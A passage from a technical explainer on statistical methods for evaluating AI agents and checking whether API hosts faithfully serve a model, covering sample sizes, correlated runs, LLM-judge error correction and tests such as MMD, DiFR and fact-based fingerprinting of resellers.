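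A low baseline doesn't guarantee enough power, because the rises that matter may be small too. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined published UK death rates for six kinds of operation. About 3% of colon cancer patients died within 90 days of surgery, and the median surgeon had 55 cases in three years. With that many cases, a surgeon whose patients died three times as often would exceed the 95% limit only about 20% of the time. Reaching 90% power would take over 200 cases. All but one of the surgeons had acceptable results, but Harrison and colleagues argue that this isn't reliable evidence of acceptable performance. They recommend judging individual surgeons on common outcomes and studying rare ones mainly by hospital. A tester could similarly compare agents on ordinary failures and count rare events, such as deleted records, across all of a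 vendor's agents.

### Repeated runs of the same task

These sample sizes assume independent runs, and repeated runs of one task are correlated. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. If a source attempts each task m times, its n runs carry about as much information as

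n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a standard adjustment that *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) also uses. With a ρ of 0.2, 200 runs made up of eight attempts at each of 25 tasks are worth about 83 independent runs. But ρ can be much higher. The agent described earlier that got the same result in all eight attempts on most tasks must have had a ρ of at least about 0.6. At that value, the 200 runs are worth only 38.

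Correlation between runs of the same task is easy to overlook when planning a test. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans 864 runs for each side of a comparison, spread over 144 tasks. If this correlation (ρ) is about 0.2, those runs are worth 400 to 550 independent runs, enough to detect a difference of 8 to 10 points. The figure in an earlier draft was 4 to 5 points.

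It is therefore usually better to use the budget on new tasks than on repeats. The advantage is smaller when every source attempts the same tasks, because much of the difference in task difficulty then cancels out when the sources are compared.

### Dividing the runs among the sources

Now suppose the tester can evaluate 4,000 runs from live traffic. Four busy agents each handle 20% of the jobs, and 16 quiet ones each handle 1.25%. The table compares three ways of dividing the runs. The detection columns give the chance of catching a rise from 60% to 75% in one agent.

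| Allocation | Runs per busy agent | Runs per quiet agent | Detection, busy agent | Detection, quiet agent | Standard error of the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to traffic | 800 | 50 | Over 99% | 15% | 0.77 points |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 92% | 92% | 1.40 points |
| At least 150 each, the rest by traffic | 400 | 150 | Over 99% | 77% | 1.00 points |

Giving every source a minimum number of runs and allocating the rest by traffic seems a sensible default. Proportional allocation gives the most precise pooled rate but would miss most faults in quiet agents. Equal allocation gives busy agents no extra runs, although a fault in a busy agent affects 16 times as many jobs as one in a quiet agent. If a busy agent's failure rate rises by only 5 points, the chance of detecting the rise is 42% with proportional allocation, 14% with the default and 5% with equal allocation.

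The tester can do better with the same 4,000 runs by splitting them into two waves. The first wave gives each agent 100 runs, and the second gives 500 new runs to each of the four agents with the highest failure rates in the first. If one agent's rate has risen to 70%, this method detects it a little over 80% of the time, compared with 41% for equal allocation. The tester should apply the limits only to the new runs, because selecting agents for their high failure rates biases their first-wave rates upwards.

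Clinical trials use a similar approach. Sponsors used to visit hospitals often and check all their records, but now they can compare the hospitals' data centrally and visit the unusual ones (Hatayama and Yasui, 2020, *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials*). The usual methods for comparing them work poorly early in a trial, when there are few hospitals with few patients. The first wave of agent runs can also be too small. With 20 runs per agent instead of 100, the agent that fails 70% of the time would be among the worst four only about half the time.

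### Small trial releases

Companies often run canary tests, in which they try new software on a small share of traffic before releasing it fully. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) presents a method from Netflix that lets engineers check such a test continuously without extra false alarms, though no method can make up for too few runs per agent.

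Suppose 20 agents handle 1,000 jobs each per day, and the operator sends 2% of the jobs through a new model version. That gives 400 runs a day but only 20 per agent. If the new version raises one agent's failure rate from 60% to 75%, that agent must fail at least 19 of its 20 runs to exceed its 99.8% limit, which happens about 2% of the time. Collecting the 361 runs per agent needed to detect a 10-point rise would take about 18 days.

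But if the new version makes every agent 10 points worse, the 400 runs together have an 86% chance of revealing it on the first day. Spreading the release thinly can therefore reveal a fault that all agents share but not one that affects a single agent. The operator could instead send all 400 runs through one agent each day. Covering all 20 agents would take about as long, but the operator would get usable results for the riskiest agents first.

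### Sampling logs from every source

People can read far fewer logs than a grader can score. If a reader picks 40 of the 4,000 runs at random, each agent contributes two on average, but the chance of missing a particular agent altogether is about

0.95⁴⁰ = 13%

The sample will miss two or three of the 20 agents on average, and it will include all of them only about 4% of the time.

Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a separate random sample from each agent. The reader can also divide each agent's runs into failed, successful and ungraded ones, and read more of the kind most likely to show a problem. To estimate a rate for the whole agent, the reader weights each group's rate by its share of the agent's runs.

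Two logs per agent is still very few. In the earlier example, one agent deleted records in 12 of its 120 failures. Two randomly chosen failures would include a deletion only 19% of the time, while 30 would include one about 97% of the time.

The reader can give every log its own chance of selection instead of using fixed groups. Pinterest uses this method to estimate the share of views that goes to rule-breaking content (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Posts with many views or a high risk score are more likely to enter the daily sample, but every post has some chance. Pinterest then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. The same sample provides separate rates for different countries and parts of the site.

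For agents, the risk score could depend on a run's length or cost. But if some logs are much more likely to be selected than others, a single log can dominate the estimate. A log with a 1% chance of selection represents 100 logs, so if it is bad, it adds 100 to the estimated number of bad logs. A shared sample can also leave small sources with very few logs, so each source still needs a minimum.

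### When the reader finds nothing

If a reader finds no deleted records in 30 logs, the agent may still delete records in some of its runs. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n random logs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, the logarithm of the left side is about −nr, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So r is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If 30 logs show nothing, the rate could still be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% requires about 300 logs.

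The limit applies only to the group that the reader sampled. If 40 logs, two from each of 20 agents, contain no deletions, the deletion rate across all the agents is probably below 7.5%. But for any one agent, the upper limit is 78%, calculated exactly rather than with the approximation. The rule also assumes that the reader would recognise the event.

### Screening every log with an automated judge

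An automated judge, usually a language model, can read every log and flag suspicious runs. People then check random samples of the flagged runs, to see how many flags are right, and of the unflagged runs, to see what the judge missed.

Suppose the judge flags 20 of an agent's 200 runs for deleting records. People check all 20 and confirm 10. They also read 60 of the 180 unflagged runs and find two that deleted records, which suggests about six among all 180. The estimated total is 16 runs, or 8%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Counting every flagged run would have given 10%, and counting only the confirmed ones would have given 5%.

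*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business workflows, includes a check of this kind. An automated process labelled agents' turns as grounded or ungrounded, and two people reviewed 60 turns with each label. Both confirmed all 60 grounded labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the ungrounded labels and the other only 30, so about half of those labels were wrong. By the rule of three, up to 5% of the grounded labels could still be wrong, or about 900 of the 18,106 that the process assigned.

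Checking only the flagged runs would be especially misleading with a judge that misses most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of customer-transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge flags nothing, the true rate of problems could still be high, and people would have to read some of the unflagged runs to estimate it.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

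A judge can also replace the grader and decide whether each run failed. Suppose that it marks a share a of real failures as failures, and wrongly marks a share b of successes as failures. If the true failure rate is f, the judge will report a rate of

q = a × f + b × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also writes in terms of a failure rate:

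f = (q − b) / (a − b)

With a at 90% and b at 10%, the judge would report a failure rate of 58% for a healthy agent that fails 60% of its runs and 70% for a faulty one that fails 75%. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 15 points to 12. The correction recovers the faulty agent's true rate, (70 − 10)/80 = 75%, but it also divides the standard error by 0.8, making it 25% larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a and b are close together.

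For rare events, the judge's false positive rate, b, matters most. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of cases. If the judge also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases, about half its flags are wrong.

Testers have to estimate a and b from runs that people have also graded, and they often apply the same two values to everything. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, estimates a judge's error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments and applies them to 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges that this assumes constant error rates.

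### When the judge's errors differ between sources

Suppose the faulty agent's failures look convincing, so the judge catches only 70% of them instead of 90%. The judge will then report a failure rate of 55%, which the shared correction turns into 56%, making the faulty agent look better than the healthy ones. A healthy agent can also look worse than it is. If the judge wrongly fails 30% of a healthy agent's successes instead of 10%, the agent's corrected failure rate will be 70% instead of 60%.

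Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general size of this error. Written for a failure rate, it is

( f × (a′ − a) + (1 − f) × (b′ − b) ) / (a − b)

where a′ and b′ are the judge's true rates for this source and a and b are the shared ones. Collecting more runs doesn't reduce it.

Real differences between agents can be much larger than in these examples. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on code changes that 35 coding agents had written for 250 software issues. The judges saw the issue and the proposed change, and Li compared their verdicts with the projects' test results. Depending on the agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95% of the changes that had failed the tests. The range was 9.5% to 90% for GPT-5 mini and 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol.

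Among failed changes for the same issues, the judges' acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. An operator who relies on such a judge may therefore be slowest to notice faults in the best agents.

Li also compared 20 pairs of older and newer agent versions. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the newer version's rate using the judge's error rates on the older one, the average error rose to 19.5 points. The correction divides by a − b, which is about 0.25 at Gemini's median error rates, so it multiplies any change in the judge's errors by about four.

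This study is a single-author preprint, and judges that can run the code might do better. The tests are also imperfect, and the extreme rates are less certain for agents with few failed changes. But the link between stronger agents and accepted failed changes appeared again in eight configurations of a different scaffold, OpenHands, on the same issues.

### Human checks for each source

The safest remedy is for people to grade a random sample of each source's runs. The tester takes the judge's failure rate for all the source's runs and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts in the sample. Because the sample is drawn at random from the same source, the estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. Ameur and colleagues compared this method with the shared correction in a largely simulated test of four agents. The shared correction was off by up to 24.5 points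 and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, while random human checks kept the bias below 0.3 points.

They also tried concentrating the checks on runs where the human verdict was hardest to predict, while giving every run some minimum chance of being checked. This helped little, because uniform random checks had only 7.7% more variance than the best possible allocation. For most testers, a uniform random sample within each source is probably good enough.

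How much human work the judge saves depends on how well it predicts human verdicts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a formula for this. Suppose that a tester would need n* human grades without a judge. If the judge grades N runs, and R² is the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones, the number of human grades needed is

N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

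A judge that correctly labels 90% of failures and 90% of successes has an R² of about 0.63 when 60% of runs fail. To detect a 10-point rise, a tester needs 361 human grades without the judge, but only about 173 if the source has 1,000 judged runs. Even with unlimited judged runs, the tester would need about 134.

The saving can be far smaller. In Li's version comparisons, adding the judge's verdicts to the test results of both versions on 80 tasks narrowed the uncertainty interval by only 5%. Using the judge that catches 70% of the faulty agent's failures can even make the estimate less precise. With 50 human grades from that agent's 200 runs, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 6.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the human grades alone.

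Grading 173 runs from each of 20 agents would take 3,460 human grades, so most testers will want to concentrate on the doubtful agents. The judge's failure rates alone aren't enough to identify them, because the faulty agent in this example looks healthy by that measure. Having humans grade 30 randomly chosen runs per agent would take 600 grades. For the faulty agent, those grades would show a failure rate about 20 percentage points higher than the judge reported. That difference is 2.4 standard errors, which is enough reason to grade more of its runs.

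## Comparing vendors that serve the same model with a reference copy

Sometimes the faulty source is the company that runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so any host can serve the model and charge for access. These hosts all claim to offer the same model, so the tester can compare each one with a reference copy, a trusted deployment such as the developer's own service or a copy the tester runs. This comparison doesn't depend on how the other hosts perform.

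A host's copy can differ from the reference for several reasons. Many hosts save memory through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits (for example, 4 or 8 instead of 16) and slightly changes the model's choices. A prompt template puts conversations into the exact format the model requires, and a faulty template garbles the prompt. Decoding settings govern how the host picks each token from the model's probabilities. One of these is temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and a host may ignore the value a customer requests. The serving software can also have bugs, and a dishonest host can substitute a cheaper model.

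Averaging a model's results across hosts makes problems with individual hosts look like weaknesses of the model. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the 30 problems of a mathematics contest 32 times on each of 11 hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six hosts scored 93.3%, and the others scored 90.0% (Parasail), 86.7% (Groq), 83.3% (Amazon), 80.0% (Azure) and 36.7% (CompactifAI). The average across hosts is 85.1%, about 8 points below the score on most of them.

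### Repeated runs of gpt-oss-120b

One problem in that contest is worth 3.3 points, so a single run can't separate hosts that are a few points apart. Over 32 runs, each host gives 960 answers, and the standard error of a mean score near 80% is at most 1.3 points, so Azure's 13-point shortfall was too large to be chance. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. That version ignored the requested reasoning effort and always ran the model at medium instead of high. Medium-effort answers look like any others, so the fault showed up only when Azure was compared with other hosts.

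By 20 August, Azure and Groq had both risen to 93.3%. Amazon was at 80.0%, and Google Vertex, a new entry, was at 83.3%. CompactifAI probably scored low because it sells deliberately compressed models.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from late 2026, covers 15 hosts with a broader measure that combines tests of tool use, difficult questions and long documents. It gives each host's result as a percentage of a reference endpoint's. What appear to be these percentages range from 78% for Google Vertex to 104% for Amazon Bedrock, with Together AI at 81%. In August 2025, Together AI was among the leaders and Amazon was near the bottom. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that either host changed, but a host's old results are a poor guide to its current ones.

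Amazon's 104% also shows that a higher score on such an index doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful copy, since a host can beat the reference by luck or through different settings. Artificial Analysis reports failed requests separately, including rate limits and timeouts, which helps readers tell an overloaded host from a badly configured one.

### Moonshot's comparison of tool calls

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, built its own test for vendors that serve its Kimi K2 model. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that the model's performance varied between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. The test focuses on tool calls, the structured requests through which a model runs a search or opens a file. It sends a fixed set of conversations to a vendor and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's official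 service.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation of an adapted version with 2,000 conversations, defines two main measures. Trigger similarity is an F1 score for the decision to call a tool:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of conversations in which both the vendor and the official service called a tool, FP is the number in which only the vendor did, and FN is the number in which only the official service did. Schema accuracy is the share of the vendor's tool calls whose arguments fit the format declared in the request.

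vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports what happened when an engineer ran the verifier's 4,000 requests on Kimi K2 served with vLLM. The table compares the results with those of Moonshot's standard and Turbo services.

| Deployment | Tool calls | Format errors | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot Turbo | 1,301 | 0 | 1,301 |
| vLLM, before fixes | 248 | 30 | 218 |
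| vLLM, after fixes | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

The accompanying text gives 971 valid calls after the fixes, not 1,007. The F1 score after the fixes was 83.6%. The published precision and recall correspond to about 1,086 conversations in which both deployments called a tool, 239 in which only vLLM did, and 188 in which only the official service did.

After the fixes, schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76% while the number of valid calls more than quadrupled. Before the fixes, the model rarely called a tool, but most of its calls were well formed. A tester who looked only at schema accuracy would have preferred the broken deployment, so testers must report the number of calls with it, just as they must report the graded fraction with a success rate.

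Even a perfect copy wouldn't reach an F1 score of 100%, because the model's decisions are partly random. If the model calls a tool in a given conversation with probability q, two independent runs both call one with probability q². A perfect copy's expected F1 score is therefore roughly the average of q² divided by the average of q, which is below 1 unless every q is 0 or 1. A vendor that called tools in 32% of conversations, as Moonshot does, but chose those conversations at random would score about 32%.

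EvalScope gives 73% as a rough threshold for acceptance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports similarities of only 61% to 72% for some vendors. Scoring a second run of the official service against the first would show how far below 100% a faithful copy should be. Neither measure checks whether a tool call was sensible, so a vendor whose model searches for the wrong thing still gets full marks if the call is in the right format and comes at the right moment.

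### Faults between the model and the server

The vLLM deployment had the right parameters. Its largest fault was that the prompt template did not receive the setting that marks the start of the assistant's reply. For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template's code explicitly lists. Kimi's template accepted this setting without listing it, so vLLM silently dropped it. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to the user.

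Another fault occurred when earlier messages had no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's programming notation into the prompt. vLLM also discarded some otherwise valid tool calls because of their identifiers. The software that reads the model's output required identifiers such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", particularly when that style had appeared earlier in the conversation.

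In an agent evaluation, each of these faults would make the model look bad at using tools. They would affect only some tasks, because two of them depend on what the conversation already contains.

The Kimi team corrected the template, which accounts for most of the improvement. Many of the 318 remaining format errors were calls to tools that weren't listed in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. In Moonshot's service, a component called the Enforcer stops the model from naming unlisted tools.

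### The six tests of 2026

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) describes a broader verifier, released with the Kimi K2.6 model. Customers kept reporting odd benchmark scores, and misused decoding settings explained a significant portion of them. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 (a cut-off that excludes the least likely tokens) when the model reasons before answering. But Moonshot also found widespread, harder-to-explain differences between its service and other hosts.

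| Test | What it checks | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the decoding settings | Pass required |
| OCRBench | Basic image handling, in five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Preparation of varied images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers, which expose memory-cache bugs and losses from quantization | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | Trigger similarity and schema accuracy | Compared response by response |
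| SWE-Bench | Complete coding tasks by an agent | None listed |

The mathematics test suits this purpose because the official service fails only 1.6% of the time. Over 32 runs of the 30 problems, the standard error at that rate is about 0.4 points, so a drop of even 2 or 3 points would stand out.

Running all the tests in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is longer than most customers will spend on a routine check. Customers can repeat every test except SWE-Bench, the one that most resembles an agent's work. Moonshot hasn't released its version because it depends on a protected environment for running code.

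### Comparing distributions of answers

A benchmark reveals a fault only if the fault changes the score. Another approach is to ask whether the host's answers come from the same probability distribution as the reference's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test that needs only text from each side. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

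MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two of the host's answers, and E is an average over many such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, measures how alike two answers are. The kernel that worked best, based on the Hamming distance, counts the positions where two answers have the same token or character.

If the host serves the same model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble one another, and the MMD is zero apart from chance. Suppose that two reference answers match at 20% of positions, two host answers match at 30%, and a host answer and a reference answer match at 22%. The MMD is then 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.44 = 0.06. The host's answers are more similar to one another than the reference answers are, as they might be if the host used a lower temperature. To check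 whether such a value could be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text.) Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced with the parameters that Meta had published: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

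These results are weak evidence about the same companies today, but they show that the choice of prompts can change whether an endpoint passes. Three of the 11 endpoints passed on Wikipedia prompts and failed only on coding or general instructions.

### Tests that use a copy of the model

If the tester can run the model, the copy can also show how probable it considers each token in the host's answers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get one answer per prompt from the host and 100 from their own copy. They then score each answer by how high its tokens stood in the copy's ranking of possible next tokens, averaging the logarithms of those ranks. The host's answer gets a position among the 100:

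r = (number of copy's answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the models are the same, these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. If the host's model often chooses tokens that the copy considers unlikely, they bunch near 1. A standard test of uniformity, the Cramér–von Mises test, then decides whether the spread is too uneven.

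The host would have difficulty recognising the test because it sees each prompt only once and the prompts come from real conversations. The method was generally better than MMD at detecting 4-bit quantization, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models. The method flagged Llama-3.2-3B at two real hosts, Nebius and Novita.

DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, compares individual tokens. A host usually picks a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a random seed, so a tester who knows the seed can recreate it and work out which token the host should have picked. The test then measures

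δ = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_h + T × g_h)

where v is the token that the tester's copy would have picked, h is the token the host returned, s is the model's score, g is the noise and T is the temperature. When the tokens agree, δ is zero. With a faithful host, over 98% of tokens agree. The rest differ because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model given the same input 1,000 times, with no randomness in the choice of tokens, still produced 80 different outputs.

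Knowing the seed makes the test sensitive enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. If the host doesn't share its seed, the tester can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. This version of the test would miss a host that handles temperature zero correctly but applies the wrong temperature to ordinary requests.

### Obscure facts as a fingerprint

None of this works for a closed model, because the tester doesn't have its parameters. Resellers offer access to many closed models, often at a discount, and could secretly substitute a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tests resellers with questions about obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and no model answers questions about very obscure ones consistently. The test uses questions between these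 extremes, which one model answers the same way every time and others answer differently. A consistent wrong answer is as useful as a right one, because the test compares the reseller's answers with the official service's.

The tester gets candidate questions from the official service, keeps those with stable answers and asks them again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers to three of 224 questions (1.3%) changed. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 4.4%, the 99% upper confidence bound. A reseller fails if its number of mismatches would be improbable even at that rate, which here means 16 or more of the 224 questions.

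In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model. Fang and colleagues then tested 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms and flagged 12. They flagged seven of the ten endpoints for Claude Opus 4.6 and three of the eleven for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both expensive models. The other two flagged endpoints offered GLM-4.7, and they flagged none for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

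False alarms can't explain most of the flagged results. The method raised none in 44 checks of official services against themselves, so its false alarm rate is probably below about 7%, or three in 42. The difference between price tiers also suggests substitution. Seven platforms sold the Claude models in a cheap and an expensive tier, and the cheap tier of Opus failed on five of them, while the expensive tier failed on one. But Fang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, and some flagged results were close to the threshold.

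### When the answers differ but the accuracy doesn't

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared distribution tests with ordinary benchmarks on the same hosts. They examined DeepSeek V4 Flash on six third-party routes (ways of reaching the model through a particular host) and on DeepSeek's official service. One part of the test asks the model to choose a digit, sometimes with stated odds, and sends each of 12 such prompts 50 times. It then compares the host's choices with the official probabilities through the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

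KL = Σ θᵢ × log(θᵢ / πᵢ)

where θᵢ is the host's probability of choosing digit i and πᵢ is the official one. If the official service picks each of two digits half the time and a host picks one of them 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.19. Wu and colleagues subtract the amount expected by chance and call the average "average fidelity loss". These 600 one-token answers cost about a third of a US cent per route.

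The other part tests for occasional large deviations. Each route generates 20 passages of 500 tokens, and the official service calculates how much more or less surprising each passage is than it should be.

| Route | Average fidelity loss | Largest deviation in 20 passages | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.00 | 0.035 | 54% |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 0.029 | 51% |
| Ark | 0.16 | 0.029 | 60% |
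| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 0.020 | 43% |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 0.050 | 58% |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 0.035 | 52% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 0.060 | 37% |

All six third-party routes differed from the official service on the digit test by more than chance would explain. But their accuracy on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond had little detectable association with either measure. All seven routes, including the official one, scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on those questions.

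The differences may be harmless, since a host can have an unusual preference for the digit 7 and still answer chemistry questions correctly. Or the accuracy check may have been too weak to show the harm. With 198 questions, a host's failure rate would have to be about 13 points higher to have an 80% chance of crossing the 99.8% limit, even if the official accuracy were known exactly. With seven routes, a correlation would have to be about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The results fit both explanations, so failing the digit test doesn't establish that a host gives customers worse answers, and a good GPQA score isn't enough to show that it serves the same model.

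Agent tasks are a harder test of a vendor than single questions because they require many calls in a row. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, DigitalOcean had both the largest deviation and the lowest pass rate. Its pass rate fell from 83% on the shortest quarter of tasks to 14% on the longest quarter, while the average for five other routes fell from 76.5% to 28%. Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional large deviations may do more damage in long tasks. But 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts, so the host may just have been slow. The benchmark and the fidelity tests also ran at different times.

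For someone who operates agents, the test that needs fewer resources is a reasonable screen, and the more intensive one measures what matters. If the tester suspects that the faulty agent in the running example has a bad host, they can rerun its 200 tasks on a reference copy. The expected gap of 15 points is 3.2 standard errors, or more if the tester matches the results task by task.

### Hosts that divert part of their traffic

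A host can also send most requests to the right model and the rest to a substitute. The genuine answers then dilute the substitute's, just as healthy agents dilute a faulty one in a pooled rate. MMD shrinks even more because it is a squared distance. Diverting a share w of requests multiplies it by w², so a host that diverts 10% has an MMD only 1% as large as one that diverts everything, and the tester would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it.

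Fang and colleagues simulated a host that diverts some requests to a substitute model by mixing stored answers from eight pairs of models. Each request contained up to ten questions, all answered by the same model, so they counted each request as one observation. After two rounds of questions, the test had a 95% chance of detecting a substitute of similar quality once the host diverted between 22% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair. For budget substitutes, the range was 15% to 34%. A host that diverts 10% of requests would therefore usually pass the test.

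The tester can use the same answers to estimate the share of requests the host diverts to a substitute model. If the official service mismatches on 4% of questions, a known substitute on 44% and the host on 12%, the host is diverting about (12 − 4) / (44 − 4) = 20% of requests. When the substitute is unknown, the tester can repeat the calculation for several candidates and report the range. The range is useful only if the real substitute is among the candidates.

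These calculations assume that the host diverts requests at random. A host that recognises test requests can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. Moonshot's fixed conversations are especially vulnerable because a host could identify them with a lookup table. Fang and colleagues generate new questions and can reword them as ordinary chat, but no such method works against a host that recognises every test request, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge of their own test. A customer can make recognition harder by drawing test requests from its own past traffic and spreading them over busy and quiet hours.

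### Harmless differences that set off a test

A sensitive test can also flag harmless differences. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on a service run by Hugging Face, MMD flagged the service every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. MMD's kernel compares characters by position, so it found few matches. With the space restored, MMD flagged the service 21% of the time. The rank-based test, which doesn't compare characters by position, flagged it only 19% of the time even without the space.

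System prompts and temperatures can also make a genuine model look different from the reference. Fang and colleagues ran five models under six combinations of role prompt, temperature and retrieved text, and counted how often each method flagged the genuine model. MMD did so in 29 of 30 trials and KBF in none. Fang and colleagues designed KBF, though. A role prompt also changes what a model writes, so MMD correctly detected that the distributions differed, and whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the host had promised.

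KBF didn't flag any of nine hosts that served quantized models, because quantization barely affected the models' recall of facts. This tolerance is convenient for someone looking for fraud, but it doesn't help a customer who is paying for full precision.

The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which differences are acceptable and include them in the reference. Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of the model. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold using results from several kinds of hardware, which made small faults harder to detect. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 became difficult to distinguish from ordinary variation between chips.

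### Whether the official service is a fair standard

The developer's service, the obvious reference, includes more than the published model. Moonshot's service rewrites the identifiers of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, and the Enforcer blocks calls to tools that aren't available. A host that runs the published parameters perfectly but lacks these extras will score worse. That is a disadvantage for a customer choosing where to buy, but it would be wrong to accuse the host of altering the model.

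Comparing the host with the official service shows whether the customer gets an equally good product, while comparing it with a copy of the published parameters, run with the recommended settings, shows whether the host serves the model faithfully. If a host fails only the first comparison, the customer can sometimes add what is missing, for instance by renaming old identifiers before sending a request.

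Official services also have faults and change over time. Anthropic's hardware-specific faults of 2025 affected its own service, so a faithful copy would have differed from it at the time. Fang and colleagues found that the developer's own service for GLM-5 mismatched its stored answers 4.2% of the time in March 2026 and 16.5% in September. A reseller tested against the March answers could have failed in September just by passing requests on to the official service. It is safest to query the reference again on the same day as the host.

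Many who publish these tests have a stake in the results. Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the vendors it ranks, and its announcement of new verifier results also promotes its official service as better at tool calls. Wu and colleagues work at Tencent, which has a cloud business, and several of the routes they tested belong to rival cloud companies. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers behind Model Equality Testing, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses his connection and states that no host, including Together AI, saw the results before publication.

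This makes it important that outsiders can repeat the tests, although it doesn't show that the results are wrong. A developer also has good reasons to care how others serve its model. Gao and colleagues released a million model answers along with their code, and Wu and colleagues released their prompts and the results for each route. Fang and colleagues released their code but kept the platforms anonymous. Anonymity protects resellers from a mistaken accusation, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the 12 flagged endpoints, and customers can't tell whether they are affected.

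## Finding a source whose failures are of an unusual kind

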